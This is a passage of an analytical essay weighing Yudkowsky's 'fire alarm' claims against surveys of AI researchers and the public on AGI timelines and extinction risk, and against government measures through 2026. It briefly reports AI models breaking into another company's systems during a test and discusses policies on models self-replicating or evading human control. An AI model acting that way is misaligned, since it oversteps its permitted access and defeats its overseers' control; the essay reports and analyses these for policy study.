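The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task barely moved in the six years to 2022. Researchers then brought it forward by 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the two warnings appeared. The date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024.

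Researchers did not come to agree on a date, though. The average forecast from 2023 has a narrower margin of error than the one from 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this is only because they asked more people, and that the individual forecasts had not converged. Even the average forecast was spread over decades, with a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Of 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, respondents now expected machines to manage 15 later than their predecessors had, although they expected machines to outperform people at every task sooner.

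### The gap between tasks and occupations

A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, since a job consists of tasks. The two forecast dates should therefore be close together, but they have never been less than 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Perhaps people find full automation harder to believe in after thinking about specific jobs.

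A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. In 2023, people who named the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task chose one 17 years away on average. When people instead gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 50 years, their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

Yudkowsky argued that researchers have no model of progress from which they could work out a date. These gaps are good evidence for his view, because researchers with such a model would be unlikely to give dates that differ by decades depending on how the question is phrased. The trend is more trustworthy than any single date, because researchers gave earlier dates after 2022 under every phrasing.

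The surveys are also relevant to part of claim 3, in which Yudkowsky said the average researcher would still think AGI was far off when only the last piece was missing. If machines can do every task by 2030, the average respondent in December 2024 will have been wrong by more than a decade, much as he predicted. Portfolio reports the surveyors' warning that they probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. The survey may therefore miss the researchers who know most about what is coming, although they also have a financial interest in AGI being near.

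### Is it decades away or already here?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field (AAAI (2025)). It had also surveyed 475 people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, two thirds of them were academics. TechSpot reported that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question was about method, so although sceptics can cite the result as evidence that AGI is distant, a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect somebody to find a better method next year.

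The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters said 2047. To count as AGI, a system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That leaves out most manual work, which AI Impacts includes, so the panel's date ought to be earlier than AI Impacts' 2042. It may be later partly because the panelists were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which might be years after it was built.

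A much smaller survey that October gave far earlier dates. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined roughly as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. About 4% said it was impossible. With so few respondents, each share could be off by about eight points, but the median still falls around 2030, about two decades earlier than the median for the institute's panel.

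Claim 1 has therefore passed an unusually hard test. Yudkowsky predicted that experts would keep disagreeing about how many years remained until AGI, and by late 2026 about a fifth of one group thought it had already arrived.

Forecasters who follow the subject closely have at times revised their estimates in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that the people it tracks, who publish their estimates, generally moved AGI closer in 2023 and 2024 and pushed it back in 2025. All of those who changed an estimate between January and April 2026 moved it closer again. But forecasters who move in the same direction can still be far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the institute's 2025 panel was asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by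 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024, when the mean was about 18%. Across three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, according to Portfolio. The medians don't show how widely researchers disagreed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

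There is little evidence that the statements of 2023 caused much of this concern. AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey in October, more than four months after the extinction statement, and repeated a question from 2022 about the long-run effects of advanced AI. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction had fallen from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate from 14% to 9%. The median was 5%, as in 2016. Support for prioritizing AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, before either statement was published, and then only to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. The statements may have had a delayed effect, since the median for extinction doubled by the end of 2024. But researchers had also seen another year of better models by then, and nobody can separate the two effects.

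Critics doubt that the question measures anything useful. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed it. Grace replied to critics of the survey series in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) and blamed misunderstandings for people's low opinion of the method. Her team had compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar.

The estimates do seem unsettled. In 2023, 47% of respondents asked about extinction from any advance in AI put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked only about extinction because people could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The four-point difference could be chance, but people with settled estimates should give a lower number for the narrower question.

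Estimates from other groups varied even more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Time, October 2026) that he saw about a 50% chance that "we all die", which is about 130 times the superforecasters' median.

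A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers in late 2025 showed only limited agreement. They judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, so an expert could agree without fearing extinction. When they had to choose their three greatest concerns, only 27% picked the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

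### What researchers worry about without a prompt

A person who gives a probability of human extinction may not have thought about it before being asked. In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 people who had written papers on AI and asked them to name the one thing that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% wrote about keeping AI aligned or under control, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. In answer to another question, 87% said AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

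O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. The 3% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because respondents could name only one concern and no topic got more than 11%. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction might still worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen. Even so, if half of a profession sincerely believed that its work had a 10% chance of ending or permanently crippling humanity, more than 3% of its members would probably mention it.

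*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar mismatch, with the survey and the way machine-learning researchers talk in public "wildly out of step". On Yudkowsky's view, pluralistic ignorance would look like this, because worried people keep quiet in front of colleagues. A commenter suggested instead that the post read too much into the probabilities, which might not be what the researchers believe all things considered.

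The answers to the open-ended question support the commenter's view. People fill in questionnaires without colleagues watching, so fear of embarrassment cannot easily explain why so few wrote about extinction. Most researchers in 2024 probably would have given a probability of extinction if asked, but were not struggling to hide a worry about it. An alarm that made it safe to speak would have revealed less hidden concern than the surveys of probabilities suggest.

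### What the public says

Most ordinary Americans also agree that the danger is real when a pollster raises it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61% said AI could threaten humanity's future. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed in October 2025 said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The two questions differ too much to show a trend.

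Few people raise AI as a concern unprompted. When Gallup asked Americans during 2023 to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, they mostly named the government, inflation and immigration, and almost nobody named AI. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers in their study with British adults who had picked AI's harms from a list that year. The adults most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service.

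SmarterArticles describes people who read that a safety researcher fears for everyone's life and then, within the hour, open a chatbot to draft an email. In the YouGov poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Reading such a warning and still using a chatbot is not inconsistent, because one person giving up chatbots does not make anybody safer. But it means that agreeing with the pollster requires no sacrifice, and claim 2 is about actions that do.

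The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI's effects but expects slower progress. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years. On the Forecasting Research Institute's questions, the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of cases, according to Portfolio. An alarm about danger would therefore add little to what the public already says it believes, while an alarm about how near AGI is might surprise people.

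### What each group believes about the others

Fewer than half of researchers favored slowing AI progress in 2024. When AI Impacts asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. The share who wanted "much slower" progress had risen only from 5% in 2023 to 9%. Because most researchers didn't favor slowing down, it could not be common knowledge that they did, whatever they believed about each other.

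This may have changed by late 2026. Nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which may describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping them. If most researchers now want this, it matters a great deal whether they know that most of their colleagues do too.

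Very few studies have asked people to estimate how worried others are about AI. The closest is a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of respondents thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. Respondents also predicted their colleagues' answers to a range of questions, and greatly overestimated how many believed that simply scaling up current methods would solve practical problems. This mistake about colleagues' beliefs differs somewhat from the one Yudkowsky described, because these researchers thought their field had more faith in rapid progress than it did.

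In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. That was down from 59% the year before, so the warnings changed the figure little, if at all. Respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Still, a researcher who knew this result would have reason to fear that colleagues would attribute her own worry to confusion, even though most respondents gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance.

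The Forecasting Research Institute asks panelists to predict each other's future opinions. On average, they expect 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress has been closest to a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share and the probability of rapid progress could be very different. If everyone will recognise rapid progress once it happens, 23% is about the chance of it happening. But if people will disagree whatever happens, a panelist may be sure that about 23% will say "rapid" and have no idea whether they will be right.

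Without direct evidence, the best guide may be a study of a related subject. In 2024, psychologists asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans whether they supported various laws and institutions to protect future generations, and asked another 1,000 to guess how much support there was. People in both parties were largely in favour, but the guesses were far too low. Correcting people's guesses also increased their own support. Earlier research had found that people similarly underestimated support for climate policy.

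The analogy fits the American public better than it fits AI researchers. If most Americans think AI may destroy humanity and each assumes this is a minority view, publicising the polls might embolden them. Researchers in 2024 had no hidden majority for slowing down, so learning each other's views would have shown them a three-way split.

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). That is close to Yudkowsky's picture, though it is one man's account. But Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, then said publicly, while still working there, that he put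 the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. In 2023, Hinton had felt he should leave Google before speaking freely. Saying that AI may kill everyone has evidently become safer, as Grace would expect.

### Crying wolf

Some people who took the danger seriously worried in 2023 that the warnings had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years off, they reasoned, people would look back in 2028 on a fuss about extinction that had come to nothing, and would be harder to convince just as the real danger began. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the early warnings silly. The first group answered that the warnings would look foolish precisely because the products were impressive and seemed harmless.

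The 2023 documents contained no dates, so critics had little to refute. Hinton's guess of five to twenty years cannot be proved wrong until 2043. Critics can more easily mock campaigners who asked for strict rules on models that later proved harmless, although asking for a precaution is not the same as predicting a disaster.

Later warnings gave probabilities, and a safe outcome would count against some of these more than others. Suppose you start out 50% confident that a forecaster is right about the risk and 50% confident that there is no risk. If he gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, as Hubinger roughly did, and the decade passes safely, your confidence in him should fall only to 47%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) relays a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated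 slowdown. If three years passed safely without either, your confidence in his forecast should fall from 50% to 23%. Most people do not do this calculation and may feel equally misled by both forecasts.

Attention faded after 2023, but belief in the danger persisted. According to a Bloomberg article that the Greek news site Insider.gr summarised in September 2026, the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, as interest turned to AI's economic promise and risks. Yet the median researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction doubled between the surveys of 2023 and 2024, and a majority of Americans told YouGov in late 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

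The warnings of 2023 also did not stop people from listening to the next ones. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and other developers soon reported similar incidents. When Coxon resigned that September, newspapers and broadcasters in several countries covered the story. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano said the danger was near, which made his warning more specific than the 2023 statement and easier to hold against him if nothing happens.

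## What did governments do, and what lasted?

Within eight months of the pause letter, the American president had ordered AI developers to report on their largest models, and 28 countries had signed a declaration warning of catastrophic harm. Yudkowsky's claim 5 is that a shock will not make a failing institution competent, so the speed of this response matters less than how much of it was still in force at the end of 2026.

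### Washington in 2023

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI systems above some level of capability and could revoke those licences. He suggested safety tests, such as checking whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then said Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman responded by discussing jobs, and another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear.

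Yudkowsky had expected laboratory heads to replace the worry about extinction with a more respectable one. Here a senator did so, and the laboratory head went along with it. Congress did not create the proposed agency.

On 21 July, the White House instead got promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangers before release, protect unreleased models from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated media. The tests were to cover loss of control, in the form of models' capacity to "self-replicate". The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the government had no way to punish a company that broke them.

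President Biden went further on 30 October with Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the government on the training, the model's security and its safety test results. That threshold was several times outside estimates of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade "human control or oversight" through deception. This reporting requirement was the only binding duty that the federal government placed on frontier developers in 2023, and it did not prevent them from releasing a model that had failed its safety tests.

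### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Two days later, Britain opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. The declaration warned of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the causes. In 2017 Yudkowsky had complained that the authorities kept steering talk of existential risk towards self-driving cars, but now the world's main governments were describing the danger in terms close to his own.

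The declaration placed no duties on developers. Its signatories affirmed only that companies building the most capable systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe.

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. The British institute grew out of a task force with £100 million to spend, and the American one was part of the government's standards agency. Both could test models, but only if companies let them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 giving the American institute access to major new models before release.

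At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. On paper this is stronger than any promise from 2023, though each company sets its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

### What changed in 2025

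Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to require quarterly reports but had not finalized it.

Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The French hosts had named it the AI Action Summit, and the next, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris declaration, which was mainly about open, inclusive and sustainable AI, but for different reasons. The British government complained that the text did too little about national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had lost interest in the danger.

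Both institutes got new names that year. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. It dropped its work on bias and free speech but kept studying loss of control, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. If anything, its new remit is closer to the danger Yudkowsky had in mind. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign AI. That remit is a poor fit for an unproven danger such as loss of control.

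### The laws that passed

California's legislature tried to go further than Biden. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable harm, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be as dangerous.

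A year later, Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and its largest fine is $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since passed a law as well.

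These laws survived several federal attempts to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The main attempts of the following year were not statutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Some states did weaken their laws. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a version that drops many of the testing requirements. The 2024 law was mainly about discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending, so the change is weak evidence of how states treat loss of control.

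The strongest law is the EU's AI Act. Its first draft, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, negotiators worked out such rules, agreeing on them in December 2023. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group. Developers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four risks they must always assess.

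These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The EU also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or judging creditworthiness, from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. The delay covers the rules on loans, Yudkowsky's example of a respectable concern. The EU did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

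### The accord and the task force

Trump moved partway back towards oversight in 2026. In June he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the following month. On 29 September, executives from six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. In what Trump called "self-policing", they promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, to stop them hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways, and to submit to outside audits.

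The accord now has deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The White House described the controls as monitoring "the alignment of models". Less than two years after revoking an order about evading human control, the president was asking companies to watch for something similar. The commitment to a board committee is looser, as the companies only "will aim" to have one meet by the end of January.

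In October, Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study three areas, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its charter also reportedly proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026)). The government is therefore studying whether to require reports, three years after Biden required developers to report on their largest models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force had no lasting strategy backed by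 Congress, and the fate of Biden's order suggests she is right to worry.

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte have their own bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from adding new duties in those areas, but in November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had not passed this or any other comprehensive AI law when a panel met in Washington on 1 December to discuss whether federal law should override state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, complained there about a provision that would hold states back for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

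Voters may change this. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, though opposition to data centres draws heavily on concerns about electricity bills, noise and pollution. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new majority's incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

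### Talks with China

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

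Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi came closer to naming the wider danger when, according to the Chinese state news agency, he told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

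Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, because superintelligence "may be too super". He did not say what they would contain or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had just vowed to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". So far the two leaders have only agreed to talk, but an agreement between the two leading AI powers would remove the most common excuse for not slowing down, that the other side would carry on.

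### Binding, voluntary and withdrawn

| Measure | What it asked of developers | Loss of control named? | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Binding** | | | |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Yes, in the code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
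| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| **Voluntary** | | | |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models before release, protect them from theft | Yes, as self-replication | Never enforceable |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nothing specific | Yes | Still stands as a statement |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Hold back models whose risks are intolerable | No, only "severe risks" in general | Companies set their own limits |
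| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls, auditors, board committees | Partly, as alignment and unintended access | First deadlines at the end of December |
| US–China talks, 2024–2026 | Nothing | Yes, mostly for weapons | No published terms for the "guardrails" |
| **Withdrawn or blocked** | | | |
| Executive Order 14110 | Report on training and safety tests | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
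| California's SB 1047 | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, audits | Yes, as harm a model causes with little human oversight | Vetoed in September 2024 |

Governments have described the danger since 2023, and most of these documents, including the ones that failed, mention loss of control in some form. The measures differ much more in what happens to a developer who ignores them.

### Was COVID-19 a rehearsal?

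Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued in 2022 that governments had already had a practice run for AI and failed it. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or deadly in order to study it. The COVID-19 pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Whether the virus escaped from a laboratory is still disputed, but the pandemic showed what such an escape could do, and it should count as a warning shot if anything does.

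Soares also thought that a ban on dangerous virus research should have been easy to achieve. Governments pay for much of the research, so they could stop it by withholding money, and by his account only a handful of scientists strongly wanted it. Some of the world's richest companies back AI, and the argument that it will end in catastrophe is more abstract. If governments could not agree to ban dangerous virus research after a pandemic, he reasoned, they would not agree to restrain AI after some smaller accident. In early 2021 he had urged people in effective altruism to work on biological risk for this reason. By late 2022 he thought they had achieved almost nothing.

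He had some sympathy for the hope that advisers who took such risks seriously would be more senior by the next crisis, but he wanted to know why sensible people should be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

Several readers replied with cases where governments had done better. Governments had repaired their computers in time for the year 2000, tightened security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. They also track asteroids, and in that case the warning harmed nobody. After fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, Congress pressed NASA to look for large objects that might hit the Earth, and by about 2011 NASA had found more than 90% of those over a kilometre wide.

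These cases show that governments sometimes respond sensibly to a warning, but they are less useful as a guide to AI. Everyone knew when the year 2000 would arrive, and programmers knew how to fix the software fault. Nobody makes money from asteroid impacts. The response to 11 September was fast, binding and lasting, but only some of it, such as locking cockpit doors, addressed the danger directly. It also led to the invasion of Iraq, which had no such justification. One of the readers who raised these examples suggested that it matters whether a threat could reach the decision-makers themselves, whether a response is already available and whether the harm comes at a definite moment, but AI does not fit the last two conditions well.

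A reader in Britain drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the pandemic to Soares, that policy was easy to influence and too few people were trying. The British government published a biological security strategy in 2023, backed by about £1.5 billion a year. Another reader said that campaigners in other fields expect a major reform to take six to ten years, so two years of failure proves little. On the other side, someone recalled that Congress had dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill during the pandemic.

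Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, worried that a warning shot might do harm. Politicians would not learn from fear alone which rules to write, and the strictest rules might fall on the most careful developers. He considered a disaster at least a tenth as deadly as 11 September, which would be about 300 deaths. He guessed that such a warning shot in 2023 would have had an 85% chance of changing nothing important, a 12% chance of making matters much worse and a 3% chance of making them much better, though he warned that the numbers were very unreliable. None of the AI incidents of 2026 came close to causing 300 deaths.

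People may also deny that a harmless incident was a warning. A comment on *the myth of ai warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the writer Gwern on Microsoft's misbehaving Bing chatbot in 2023. He wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that someone else will see an easily patched bug. Yudkowsky described the same difficulty with smoke as a sign of fire. The White House still responded to the incidents of 2026, but this difficulty may help explain why the response was voluntary.

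### What happened to gain-of-function research

One reader asked Soares how much he would change his mind if the government restricted gain-of-function research within a year. The restrictions took two and a half years. On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. He also told agencies to suspend such work in the United States until the White House had written a new policy. The National Institutes of Health then reviewed its grants and suspended dozens of projects. The new policy was due within 120 days, but the White House missed that deadline.

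Soares's main example no longer holds in the form he gave it. The US government did curb the research, five years after the pandemic began, and it cited the danger of a laboratory accident. However, the order covers mainly research that the United States pays for, and a later president could revoke it in a day. Soares's broader complaint, that governments would do harmful things and neglect helpful ones, has held up better. Three months after the order, the same administration cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the fastest vaccines of the pandemic.

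The Obama administration had already paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function studies in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at government laboratories rather than a pandemic. The Trump administration lifted the pause in December 2017, two years before COVID-19 appeared. American policy on this research has therefore tightened and loosened with little relation to the size of the shocks, and Biden's AI order has so far followed the first half of the same pattern.

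### The budgets that consensus would unlock

Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) asked why people who feared AI did not try to delay it. In a comment on the essay that year, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that governments could spend tens of billions of dollars on research into what goes on inside AI systems if scientists and policymakers on balance thought the risk of catastrophe was high and a top priority for society. Governments were already giving such sums to their chip industries; the 2022 US semiconductor law provided about $52 billion.

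The safety institutes started with far less. Britain's task force had £100 million, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Congress gave the American one about $10 million for 2024. Together this is roughly $170 million, less than 1% of the $20 billion at the lower end of Shulman's range. Governments have spent more since, some of it outside the institutes, but even ten times as much would be less than a tenth of that $20 billion.

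This does not refute Shulman, because his condition has not been met. Many AI researchers took the risk seriously by 2024, but most of them did not want to slow down. In 2022, Shulman thought policymakers found the risk too speculative to outweigh the benefits. He recalled that President Obama had asked his science advisers about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and had concluded that the danger was not immediate enough to need attention. If so, the obstacle was uncertainty about timing, as Yudkowsky had described.

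Others in the discussion thought public feeling might be enough without the experts. Weak public opposition had slowed genetically modified crops and nuclear power, although it had done much less to slow fossil fuels, which the whole economy already depended on. The 2026 votes against data centres fit this comparison, since it is easier to block a building before it exists. The votes may slow AI a little, though the reasons for them are unrelated to extinction.

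### Does claim 5 hold for governments?

The US federal government has not passed the test proposed earlier, which requires binding and lasting measures within a year or two of a shock. Biden's order came quickly and was binding, but it did not last, and what replaced it is voluntary.

The European Union is the best counterexample to Yudkowsky's law of continued failure. It had no rules for general-purpose models before ChatGPT. Thirteen months later it agreed on rules that bind the leading developers, and these have survived a round of deregulation. Someone defending Yudkowsky could answer that the EU was already drafting AI legislation and only had to add a chapter, so it was never failing as badly as his law requires. That seems partly right, but it makes his law less useful, because we then need to know beforehand which institutions are failing badly enough. A better defense is that the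 rules leave developers to assess their own models first, and nobody yet knows whether the Commission would order a leading model off the market.

California's government seems to have learned slowly. The same governor rejected a strong bill and signed a weaker one a year later, and other states followed. This is consistent with Claim 5, which rules out a sudden awakening, but Grace's picture of concern building up through small steps describes it better.

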